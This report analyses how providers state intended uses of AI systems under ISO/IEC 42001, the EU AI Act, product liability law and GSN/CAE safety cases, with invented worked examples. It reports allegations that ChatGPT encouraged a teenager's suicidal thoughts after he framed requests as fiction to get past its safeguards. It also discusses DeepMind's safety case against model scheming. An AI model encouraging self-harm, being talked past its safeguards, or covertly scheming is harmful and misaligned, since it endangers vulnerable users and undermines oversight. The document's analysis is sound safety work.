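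In the published edition, ISO/IEC gives purpose, intended uses and unintended uses separate headings. Another part, on the deployment environment, covers the geographical area, the languages, and the environment's complexity and constraints. A further heading covers system failures and foreseeable misuse. Separate headings make omissions easier to spot than a single box for "use" would. For example, a provider that writes "worldwide" under geographical area also has to list languages under the same heading, and may notice that it tested the model in only three.

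ISO (2025) recommends assessment throughout the life of a system, including after release. The final draft lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, starting with the intended use or the users and including the data, the system's performance, its operating environment, the law, and the sectors in which the organisation works. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. If the hospital wants nurses as well as doctors to draft letters, it should revisit the assessment before giving nurses access, even though the software stays the same.

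This timing works for deliberate changes, but users of a general-purpose assistant can change how it is used without telling the provider. For example, the share of ChatGPT requests that concerned work fell sharply. A provider could set its own trigger, such as reassessing whenever an unlisted use passes 1% of conversations or as soon as any sensitive use appears. The 1% is arbitrary, but without some such threshold the provider may never have to act.

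### What certification shows

An auditor who certifies an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 examines its management system. For the invented general-purpose assistant, the auditor might ask for the latest impact assessment, check that it covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, see who approved it, and confirm that the provider updated it before releasing version 4. If the provider's procedure requires an annual review and nobody did one, the auditor should record a nonconformity.

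The auditor would not normally have the system draft 200 letters in Polish to see how many contain invented facts. The standard sets no acceptable error rate for such a task and no minimum number of uses that a provider must list. The organisation sets its own risk criteria and then has to follow them. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the organisation has a process and follows it, but weak evidence that the stated uses are complete, and weaker still that the system works for them. An auditor might object to "general-purpose tool" as a stated use, but a provider that assessed, approved and reviewed that wording on schedule would have a decent case for passing.

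Requiring a provider to keep dated assessments is still useful, because it makes it harder for the provider to claim after an accident that it had never considered a use. A customer can also ask to see the assessment, although the provider decides whether sharing it is appropriate.

A certificate applies only to the scope of the management system, which the organisation chooses. Under the standard's definitions, "the organization" can be just one part of a larger company. If the assistant's provider held a certificate for "development and operation of the consumer assistant", it would not cover the cloud service through which a hospital reaches the underlying model. Before relying on the certificate, the hospital should check which products, activities and offices it covers, and ask for the statement of applicability to see whether the provider left out A.5 or A.8.2.

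### The developer's record and the hospital's

The invented entries below show how the two records might look if both organisations filled them in honestly. The developer supplies the model behind the assistant, and the hospital uses that model for discharge letters.

| Field | Model developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (MAP 1.1) | Four tested uses in its own assistant. Open for other companies' products. | Draft a discharge letter from the notes of one admission |
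| Users (MAP 1.1) | Open, except for its own assistant | 60 ward doctors who have completed a training session |
| Setting (MAP 1.1) | Open | Three medical wards, in English, on hospital computers |
| Laws and norms (MAP 1.1) | Duties of model providers. Open for rules that depend on the use. | Patient confidentiality, medical record-keeping and, if it applies, medical device law |
| Assumptions (MAP 1.1) | Customers test their own use and keep the recommended filters on | Doctors compare each draft with the notes |
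| Risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) | Thresholds for severe misuse, such as help with weapons. Open for ordinary errors. | At most ten letters a year with a missing drug |
| Off-label uses (MAP 1.5) | Uses it forbids or advises against. Open for the rest. | Children's notes, advice on treatment |
| Task and method (MAP 2.1) | Generative language model. Task open. | Summarising, with a generative model |
| Knowledge limits (MAP 2.2) | End date of the training data, languages tested, tendency to invent facts | Local abbreviations, allergies recorded on paper. Training data open until the developer supplies details. |
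| Human oversight (MAP 2.2) | Open | The treating doctor edits and signs every letter |
| Application scope (MAP 3.3) | Open | Adults who stayed less than two weeks and are going home |

The developer has to leave the setting, the human oversight and the application scope entirely open, and most other fields partly open. Anyone estimating how often an error leads to harm would need much the same fields. The developer could fill them with phrases such as "various professional settings" or "appropriate human review", but the record would then look complete, and a hospital reading it might assume that somebody had studied settings like its own.

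An open field is more useful if the developer adds the information a customer needs to complete it. For example, the developer could write next to the human oversight field that 6% of summaries in its own tests omitted an essential point, and that the customer should measure how many of these omissions its reviewers catch. The hospital could design a trial from that entry. For high-risk uses, the developer could also ask customers to send back their completed fields, although many would refuse and some would write whatever got them access.

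The hospital's record also has a gap, because the hospital depends on the developer for information about the training data and for notice of changes to the model. If the developer replaces version 4 with version 5 overnight, the error rates the hospital measured apply to a model it no longer uses. The hospital should therefore ask for a fixed version or advance notice in its contract, and repeat its tests before switching.

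For the consumer assistant, there is no hospital to complete the open fields. A patient at home may paste in a discharge letter and ask whether to keep taking a tablet, and no organisation has trained the patient, chosen the setting or arranged for anyone to check the answer. The developer can complete a record for each of the four uses it tested and for the misuse it foresees. For all other uses, the only honest entry is "unmapped", with the name of whoever decided to release the assistant despite these gaps.

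## When regulators and courts accept a stated limit on use

Under the EU's AI Act, a written limit on use can keep a system out of the most heavily regulated category of permitted uses, as long as the provider's advertising is consistent with it. In injury lawsuits, the limit usually counts for less, because courts also consider what the provider could have foreseen.

### What counts as the intended purpose

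The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or its intended purpose may be among the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A provider whose system isn't high-risk avoids nearly all of this work, so how the Act determines a system's purpose matters a lot to providers.

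Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation, so a limit stated in a model card has no priority over a claim on the company's home page.

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but the misuse does not itself make a system high-risk. If a manager pastes CVs into an assistant sold for meal planning and asks it to pick the best candidate, the assistant's provider has not supplied a recruitment tool.

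The two definitions are easy to apply to a meal planner but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose provider may never have said whether people should use it to choose between candidates.

### The Commission's draft test

The European Commission proposed an answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Paragraphs 10 to 14 deal with intended purpose.

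In paragraph 10, the Commission restates the definitions and explains that the intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and, later, whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe what the system does and leave no ambiguity about its scope. A provider that intends the system for several contexts should describe them all, so that anyone can check whether one of them is high-risk.

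Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes, including general-purpose ones. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. It would do so especially if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. An assistant built on a current language model can at least attempt many of the text-based tasks in Annex III, so its provider could seldom argue that they are not feasible.

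The Commission wants providers to describe limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

Paragraph 12 gives the written limit considerable legal force. Whatever the provider writes, it is foreseeable that people will use a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. If the provider has consistently excluded this use, it is misuse and creates no high-risk duties for the provider. Otherwise, it is part of the intended purpose.

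The better statement from the invented assistant's provider ends by admitting that people also use the assistant for "other permitted tasks" that the provider has not tested. If the provider's policy doesn't forbid ranking job applicants, that is one of those tasks, and a regulator could conclude that the provider had left high-risk uses in scope. The provider should therefore name the high-risk uses it excludes. "Not for high-stakes decisions" would probably not be concrete enough, because a customer may not think of a first sift of CVs as a decision.

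The test is weak as a safety measure because it concerns how the provider presents the system and doesn't expressly require the provider to block an excluded use. A provider could avoid the high-risk category by stating the same clear exclusion everywhere, even if its assistant still ranked applicants for anyone who asked. An authority might object, but it would have to rely on more than the wording of paragraph 12.

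Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expects the authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need written reasons.

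The wording may still change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

The EU also gave providers more time when it amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the awaited standards, on quality management.

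### Does the provider or the user set the purpose?

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) sets out a reading on which a tool like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot does not become high-risk merely because a user could put it to a high-risk use. Under this reading, the user decides what to do with the system and so defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

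Article 25, which the Commission summarises in paragraph 14, is the basis for that transfer. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become subject to a provider's obligations in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

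The last of these matters most for general-purpose assistants. Suppose a recruitment agency with ten employees buys access to an assistant sold for drafting letters, instructs it to score applicants, and uses the scores to choose whom to interview. Because the agency has changed the assistant's purpose, it now has to do the risk management, documentation and assessment that the Act requires of a provider, even though it has never seen the system's training data.

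The original provider stops being the provider of that system. Under Article 25(2), it must cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The clear exclusion therefore shifts the high-risk duties to the agency and also relieves the original provider of handing over its documentation. The agency may then lack the information it needs to carry out those duties.

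The Act gives some support to DLA Piper's reading. Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the legislators can't have thought that every such system was high-risk from the start. Article 3(12) counts against that reading, since it defines the purpose as the use intended *by the provider*. If users defined the purpose, a provider could advertise a system for any use and leave the legal consequences to its customers.

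DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms its reading but complicates it. In its view, paragraph 12 effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and providers may find this hard to rebut because many of them advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration. "Largely confirms" seems too generous, because the reading fits a provider that has consistently excluded high-risk uses but not one that has said nothing. In the second case, the assistant is already high-risk under paragraph 12, so an agency that scores applicants with it hasn't changed its purpose. The agency is then a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and having someone oversee the system.

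It is less clear how much a user has to do to change a system's purpose. Building a scoring tool on top of an assistant surely counts. An employee pasting ten CVs into the assistant may not, although the applicants could be harmed just as much. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

### Three product pages

Here is how the draft might apply to three invented providers, whose assistants run on the same model and have the same features:

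| Page | What the sales page promises | What the terms and documentation add | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "Drafts letters, minutes and reports for office staff. Do not use it to screen, score or rank job applicants." | The same limit, plus exclusions for the other high-risk uses. Every example is a letter, a set of minutes or a report. | Not high-risk |
| Contradicted | "Two hundred CVs on Monday morning, a shortlist by lunch." | "Customers must not use the assistant for employment decisions." | High-risk |
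| Silent | "One assistant for everything your company does." | A ban on illegal use | High-risk |

The consistent provider has both limited the application and excluded high-risk uses. The limit alone might not have been enough, because a "report" could be about which applicant to hire. The sales page doesn't have to repeat every exclusion in the terms, but it shouldn't suggest that an excluded use is welcome.

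This provider could still sell to personnel departments. DLA Piper explains that the draft test for recruitment tools is whether they materially influence a decision about a person. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do. Tools that only plan interviews, spot duplicate applications or arrange the data in CVs can stay outside the high-risk category, as long as they don't affect the substance of the decision. The provider would have to document why its tool is outside that category. It wouldn't avoid the category by calling a ranking tool "assistive" or by splitting the ranking between several small tools that together shape the outcome.

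On the contradicted page, the ban in the terms is specific enough, but a customer who read the advertisement would reasonably think the assistant was for shortlisting. The provider can either withdraw the advertisement, along with any webinar, customer story or sales demonstration that makes the same promise, or keep it and meet the duties for a high-risk system. Making the ban more prominent while still advertising shortlists would not resolve the contradiction.

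The two readings lead to different results when the provider's page doesn't mention high-risk uses. Under DLA Piper's reading, the provider has no high-risk duties until a customer chooses a high-risk use, and then the duties may fall on the customer. Under paragraph 12, the provider has those duties from the day it starts selling. A ban on illegal use doesn't help, because ranking job applicants with software is legal. This provider could quickly add exclusions, but it would lose customers who want the assistant for hiring. It might do better to sell them a separate recruitment product and take only that product through the high-risk rules.

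### Medical devices and product liability

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does. Its definition draws on the label, the instructions, promotional and sales materials and statements, and what the manufacturer specified in the clinical evaluation. Courts applying the older medical device rules gave considerable weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a company sold equipment for recording brain activity and stated that it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that the equipment was still a medical device. The Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if doctors could use it for one.

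US regulators can look further into a manufacturer's conduct because they test for its objective intent. Suppose a firm labels a heart monitor "for fitness only" but sends sales staff to cardiology conferences to explain how it detects arrhythmia. The firm has probably given the monitor a medical use despite the label.

Both laws therefore allow a manufacturer to limit its product's purpose if the manufacturer acts consistently with the limit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives the manufacturer less protection. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data.

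Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, but also its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, although a court may reduce the compensation if that person was also at fault.

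The provider of the invented assistant told users not to ask how urgent an illness is. Suppose a man with chest pain asks anyway, the assistant advises him to wait, and he suffers lasting heart damage. Under the AI Act, his question could count as misuse because the provider had excluded it. Under the Directive, his lawyer would argue that the question was foreseeable, and might cite the provider's own sample, in which 8% of conversations fell under excluded uses. The published test, in which the assistant wrongly told 28 of 400 urgent patients to wait, would also help show that the provider knew of the danger.

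The provider could reply that the harm came from bad information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like a sentence in a book or the output of a faulty machine. It would still consider the provider's exclusion among the circumstances, especially if the assistant had repeated it in the conversation and told the man to call an ambulance.

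### OpenAI's terms of service in Raine v. OpenAI

In California, OpenAI is relying on its stated limits on use in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, bring claims of strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had weakened safeguards that would have ended such conversations.

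OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. TechSpot quotes its argument that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on suicide or self-harm, and that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

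OpenAI's other arguments don't depend on the terms. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued the full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company wrote that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. According to Asianet Newsable, the family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said OpenAI had not addressed the claims that it rushed the model to market and that the model helped with his suicidal ideation.

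"Unforeseeable" is the most important word in OpenAI's list. In California, misuse defeats a strict liability claim outright only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, though lesser misuse may reduce the damages. The ban in OpenAI's terms makes it harder for the company to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged their son's messages. OpenAI can answer that it foresaw the general danger and put safeguards in place. It can add that their son got around them by saying he was writing about a fictional character, but this defense relies more on the safeguards than on the terms.

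The terms may help a little more against the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users, but a referral to a crisis line during a conversation is a much better warning than a clause few teenagers will have read. The provision about relying on the output has little bearing on the parents' main complaint, which is about encouragement rather than false information. California also allows minors, or their representatives after a minor's death, to disown most contracts, so OpenAI may have trouble enforcing the terms as a contract against a 16-year-old.

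No reported ruling has decided how much weight the terms deserve. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February in the San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped the Raines' case with similar suits. He put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By a hearing in July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation could take years.

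Other plaintiffs are using OpenAI's public statements against it. Eight US states sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states count even the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a façade of safety. An age rating is a statement about who should use a product. If the states prove their allegations, the ratings will have given parents a reason to trust an app that was unsuitable for their children.

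Courts have been more receptive to a limit that matches what the software does. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* compares ChatGPT with LegalZoom, an online service whose terms begin by stating that it is not a law firm. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that LegalZoom was not practising law without a licence. The court reasoned that helping customers fill in legal forms with information they supplied was not legal advice. A general-purpose assistant can also read a customer's eviction notice, suggest a defence and draft the letter to the landlord, so the same disclaimer would be less likely to persuade a court.

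## Using the statement in a safety case

A safety case relies on a limit on use to argue in advance that a system is safe enough to release, whereas a court looks at such a limit after someone has been hurt.

In a safety case, a statement of intended use can serve as context that defines what the safety claim is about, as an assumption that people will keep to the stated uses, or as a claim that they do keep to them, supported by its own evidence. The wording may be the same for all three, so a reader can easily believe that somebody has checked how people use the system when nobody has.

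### Two notations for the same argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence explains in *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* that long textual descriptions are often incomplete or unclear, or contain unstated assumptions.

Work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines six kinds of element and two kinds of arrow. An arrow with a solid head leads from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head leads from a claim to its context, assumptions and justifications.

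Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three elements. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, has safety case authors explain terms and scope inside the claim. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter form of CAE in which authors may mark some claims as assumptions, and every branch of the argument must end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk, meaning a doubt that remains after all the work.

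Here is how part of a safety case for the invented assistant would look in each notation:

| Job in the argument | GSN | CAE | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author asserts | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | Version 4 is acceptably safe for its four listed uses. |
| How the parts support it | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Argue over each listed use in turn |
| What the tests found | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Report on 200 drafts per language |
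| What the terms mean | Context | Text inside the claim | Statement of intended use, version 4 |
| What the author needs but does not prove | Assumption (oval marked A) | Claim marked as an assumption | Users compare each summary with the original. |
| Why the author chose this approach | Justification (oval marked J) | Narrative beside the argument | Error rates differ by task. |

Drawing the boxes makes some gaps easier to find, although, as SCSC points out, it doesn't make the top claim true. When an author breaks a claim into parts, Bloomfield and Rushby usually expect a side-claim that the parts together make up the whole. For the assistant, the side-claim might be that the top claim covers only the four listed uses. This is true by definition if the top claim is "acceptably safe for its four listed uses". If the top claim is only "acceptably safe", the side-claim is false, because 38%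 of the conversations in the provider's sample fell outside the list.

### The statement as context

In GSN, context limits the scope of a claim and of every claim below it. With the statement as context, the provider claims only that version 4 is safe when adults use it on the website or app for the four listed tasks. The other 38% of conversations don't affect whether that claim is true.

Readers may interpret a reference to the statement of intended use differently from how the safety case's author meant it. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found that the definitions of a context box in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) allow several readings. Suppose the box under the top claim about an AI assistant contains only "Statement of intended use, version 4". The author may mean that people really do use the assistant as the statement describes, may be identifying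 the uses that the claim is about, or may only be pointing to a document with more details. A reviewer has to check the first of these, because the conclusion would rest on it, but has nothing to check if the author is only identifying the uses.

Under SCSC's rules, an author shouldn't use context to support a claim. SCSC's examples of mistakes include a context box stating that a system has no common-mode failures, which are single faults that disable several parts at once. The claimed failure rate depends on that statement, so it belongs in an assumption box. If an intended-use statement is read as "People use the assistant for the listed tasks", it needs checking and, for the same reason, can't be context.

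A reviewer can still require three things of a statement that serves as context. It should be precise enough that two readers would sort the same requests the same way. It should also be consistent with the rest of the argument below it. If the statement lists ordinary adults as the users, for example, a test in which professional editors checked the summaries would contradict it. Finally, its scope should be wide enough for the decision. SCSC warns against arguments such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays", which may be sound but don't help anyone who has to approve the system for the whole week. A company deciding whether to release the assistant to the public needs a conclusion about all the conversations it will have, but the claim about listed uses covers only 62% of them.

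### The statement as an assumption

An assumption in GSN is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and leaving it unsupported is often legitimate. Adelard suggests using explicit assumptions to mark uncertainty or points that another party has to settle. For example, the developer of the model that drafts the hospital's discharge letters could assume that a doctor compares every draft with the notes. The hospital could then make that assumption a claim in its own safety case and test whether doctors do so.

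The consumer assistant has no such party, so its provider can never support the assumption that people at home will keep to the listed uses.

Reviewers can't demand proof of an assumption, but they can demand exact wording, preferably with a number. "Users will generally follow the guidance" is hard to contradict with any data. Reviewers can also ask who can confirm the assumption and which claims would fail if it were false, and they can compare it with what the provider already knows. The sample of 1,000 conversations shows that people don't keep to the listed uses, so the provider has to drop the assumption that they do, change the product or make a claim that the data support.

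### The statement as a claim with its own evidence

"At least 99% of conversations fall under the listed uses" is a claim, because the provider can check it. It needs evidence, such as a labelled sample of conversations and perhaps tests of a filter that blocks other uses.

Graydon discusses an example of this kind from Hawkins and colleagues, who sketched a safety case for an insulin pump. They use the pump's design documents as context, but these would no longer describe the pump if a patient altered it. They therefore argue separately that the remaining doubt is acceptable because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and checks inside the pump would very probably reveal it. The argument would be weak if it relied only on patients being responsible, but it is supported by the lack of reported tampering and by the checks, which guard against a patient who does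 tamper.

The hospital could find similar evidence for its discharge-letter tool. If doctors can open the tool only from a patient's record on three wards, and it has no box for typing questions, the hospital can show that other uses are rare.

For the assistant, the evidence contradicts the claim. SCSC advises the author of a safety case to look for more evidence in this situation and, if there is none, to rewrite the claim to match the existing evidence and then review every claim that depended on it. The sample supports the claim "About 62% of conversations fall under the listed uses", with a 95% interval of about 59% to 65%. The provider then has to either narrow the top claim too or add an argument about the remaining conversations.

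A reviewer can challenge a claim about use with contrary evidence, such as a second sample with more excluded conversations. The reviewer can also accept the evidence but challenge the inference drawn from it. In SCSC's example, a car is travelling at 80 mph, but the driver may not be breaking the speed limit because the road is private. Similarly, if a classifier recognises excluded requests only in English, a result of almost no excluded use doesn't show that people keep to the list.

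### If use stays inside U, harm stays below r

Engineers who combine separately tested parts often state the conditions each part requires and what it is guaranteed to do under them. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For a statement of intended use, it takes the form "If use stays inside U, the rate of harm stays below r", where U is the set of stated uses and r is a limit such as one serious error in 10,000 conversations.

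Tests on the stated uses can support the guarantee that harm stays below r as long as use stays within U, the set of uses the statement defines. The statement gives no evidence that use will stay within U. If people go outside U, the guarantee remains true but no longer bounds the expected harm.

The overall rate of serious errors also depends on what happens outside U. If *p* is the share of use inside U, the overall rate is *p* × (rate inside) + (1 − *p*) × (rate outside). A provider with no evidence about the rate outside U can't rule out that every conversation there goes seriously wrong. Suppose its limit is two serious errors in 10,000 conversations overall, and it has shown a rate of one in 10,000 inside U. It can then allow only about one conversation in 10,000 to fall outside U, but 3,800 in 10,000 of the assistant's conversations do.

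*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes probabilistic contracts of this kind for AI agents, which plan with a language model and act through software or machines. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One layer of software checks the plan against the request and the rules. Another checks current conditions against the robot's operational design domain, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure has closed it to visitors. A third controls the robot's movements. Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. Outside the domain, the later guarantees no longer hold, however capable the robot is.

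Bensalem and colleagues' position paper leaves open how to estimate the probabilities from real runs and what to do when conditions drift. But the design includes a mechanism for making the assumption true, which the assistant's safety case lacks. The robot can check whether a room is open, but a chat assistant would need a filter that recognises what a person is trying to do from what they type, which is harder.

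### The sum for the assistant

Assume that a serious error occurs in one in 10,000 conversations under listed uses, one in 1,000 under permitted but unlisted uses, and one in 100 under excluded uses. For excluded uses that are harmful in themselves, such as writing malware, helpful answers count as serious errors. The overall rate is then:

0.62 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.00116

This is about twelve times the rate for listed uses. At a million conversations a day, the errors divide up as follows:

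| Uses | Conversations a day | Assumed rate | Serious errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 620,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 62 |
| Permitted but unlisted | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| Excluded | 80,000 | 1 in 100 | 800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 860 | 1,162 |

A safety case about the listed uses could be correct in every detail and leave out about 95% of the serious errors.

If a provider blocked every excluded use, 362 serious errors would remain in 920,000 conversations. That rate, about 0.00039, is nearly four times the rate for listed uses, because unlisted uses account for 300 of the 362 errors. Once a provider fully enforces its exclusions, only work on the unlisted uses will help.

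Real filters also make mistakes. The classifier in the earlier example caught 90% of excluded conversations and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. Used as a filter, it would leave about 431 serious errors in the 900,400 conversations it let through, a rate of 0.00048, and block 27,600 permitted conversations a day. The result would be worse if people reworded blocked requests until one got through.

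### Which of these numbers a provider could measure

The shares are the easiest numbers to measure. The provider can draw a larger sample, have people check the labels and repeat the count every month. Given the sampling error in a sample of 1,000, the excluded share could be between about 6.3% and 9.7%, or 630 to 970 serious errors a day at the assumed rate. The error rates are much less certain than the shares.

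The provider can test the listed uses, but it would need about 30,000 test conversations without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than the assumed one in 10,000. Its published tests had between 200 and 500 cases for each use and language. Even 500 cases without a serious error would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which is sixty times the assumed rate.

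The provider also has to decide what counts as serious. In its tests, 6% of summaries omitted an essential point. For summaries, the assumed rate is realistic only if no more than one in 600 of those omissions is serious.

The provider can estimate the rate of serious errors in unlisted uses without listing those uses. If its privacy rules allow, it can draw unlisted conversations at random and have experts grade the answers. At one serious error per 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three, enough to suggest the order of magnitude but not a precise rate. The experts would have to cover everything from tax to plumbing, and they would often not know enough about the user's situation to judge the answer.

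The provider's only relevant result for excluded uses is that the assistant wrongly advised 28 of 400 urgent patients (7%) to wait. That rate applies only to urgent patients, and most people who ask about a symptom don't need urgent care. The rate across all excluded conversations would match the assumed one in 100 if about one in seven came from an urgent patient and none of the others went seriously wrong. The provider can't determine that proportion from its logs, because users may not know how ill they are.

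None of these measurements shows how often an error leads to harm. The man with chest pain may read the bad advice and call an ambulance anyway. An employer or a hospital can follow up such cases, but the provider of a consumer app mostly depends on complaints, incident reports and the few users who answer a survey.

### Why the rates change with the context

The sum treats each error rate as fixed. That may be reasonable for a valve, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is risky for an AI system. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write a specification first. The system they build then gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so the safety argument largely holds until the design changes. Developers of a language model instead train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece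 of text, and discover afterwards what it can do.

The model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request. Its risks change when someone trains it further, moves it to a new setting or adds scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through several steps. Some failures, such as those that users bring out through role-play, appear only in tests that resemble real deployment. A person who asks the model to play a doctor in a novel, and then describes their own chest pain, may get different advice from someone who asks directly.

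An error rate therefore describes a model in a particular configuration and setting. A rate the provider measured for drafting letters in its own app may not apply once a customer adds new standing instructions and lets the model send the letters. A statement that lists only tasks would not show this change, because the task would still be listed as "drafting letters".

Lee and colleagues also point out that a company that builds on another firm's model may be unable to prevent the system it tested from changing. The hospital has the same problem. They propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. For a statement of intended use, the obvious measurement is the share of conversations outside the listed uses. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which has a far narrower purpose than a general assistant.

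### An undefined deployment in Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined the safety case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months.

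The top claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y", and the reviewers had trouble telling what either term covered. They found no system model, meaning a description of the system the argument is about. "AI model" could refer to the language model alone, or to the model with its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails. The difference matters because a model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change code.

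DeepMind described deployment Y as "internal deployment". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. DeepMind also didn't specify in the published case which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. "Internal" limits only who uses the model, so it is a broader statement of use than it sounds. It covers both a researcher who asks the model to summarise a paper and an engineer who lets it edit Android's code.

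In GSN, the deployment is context, and unless the safety case defines it, readers can't know which claim they are accepting. Stephen Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain a model of the environment the developer assumed, whether or not the developer wrote it down. They would expect the model to include details such as the types of user, their tasks, the system's access permissions and how far the system acts without human approval.

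The reviewers also recommend asking how long a safety case is valid and why. DeepMind extended its case to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to measurable criteria. This concerned the reviewers because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively improving. Planning and situational awareness make a model more useful at work, but could also help it to scheme. The reviewers want a safety case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it. It should also define its limits by model version, deployment context and capability, and list events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment.

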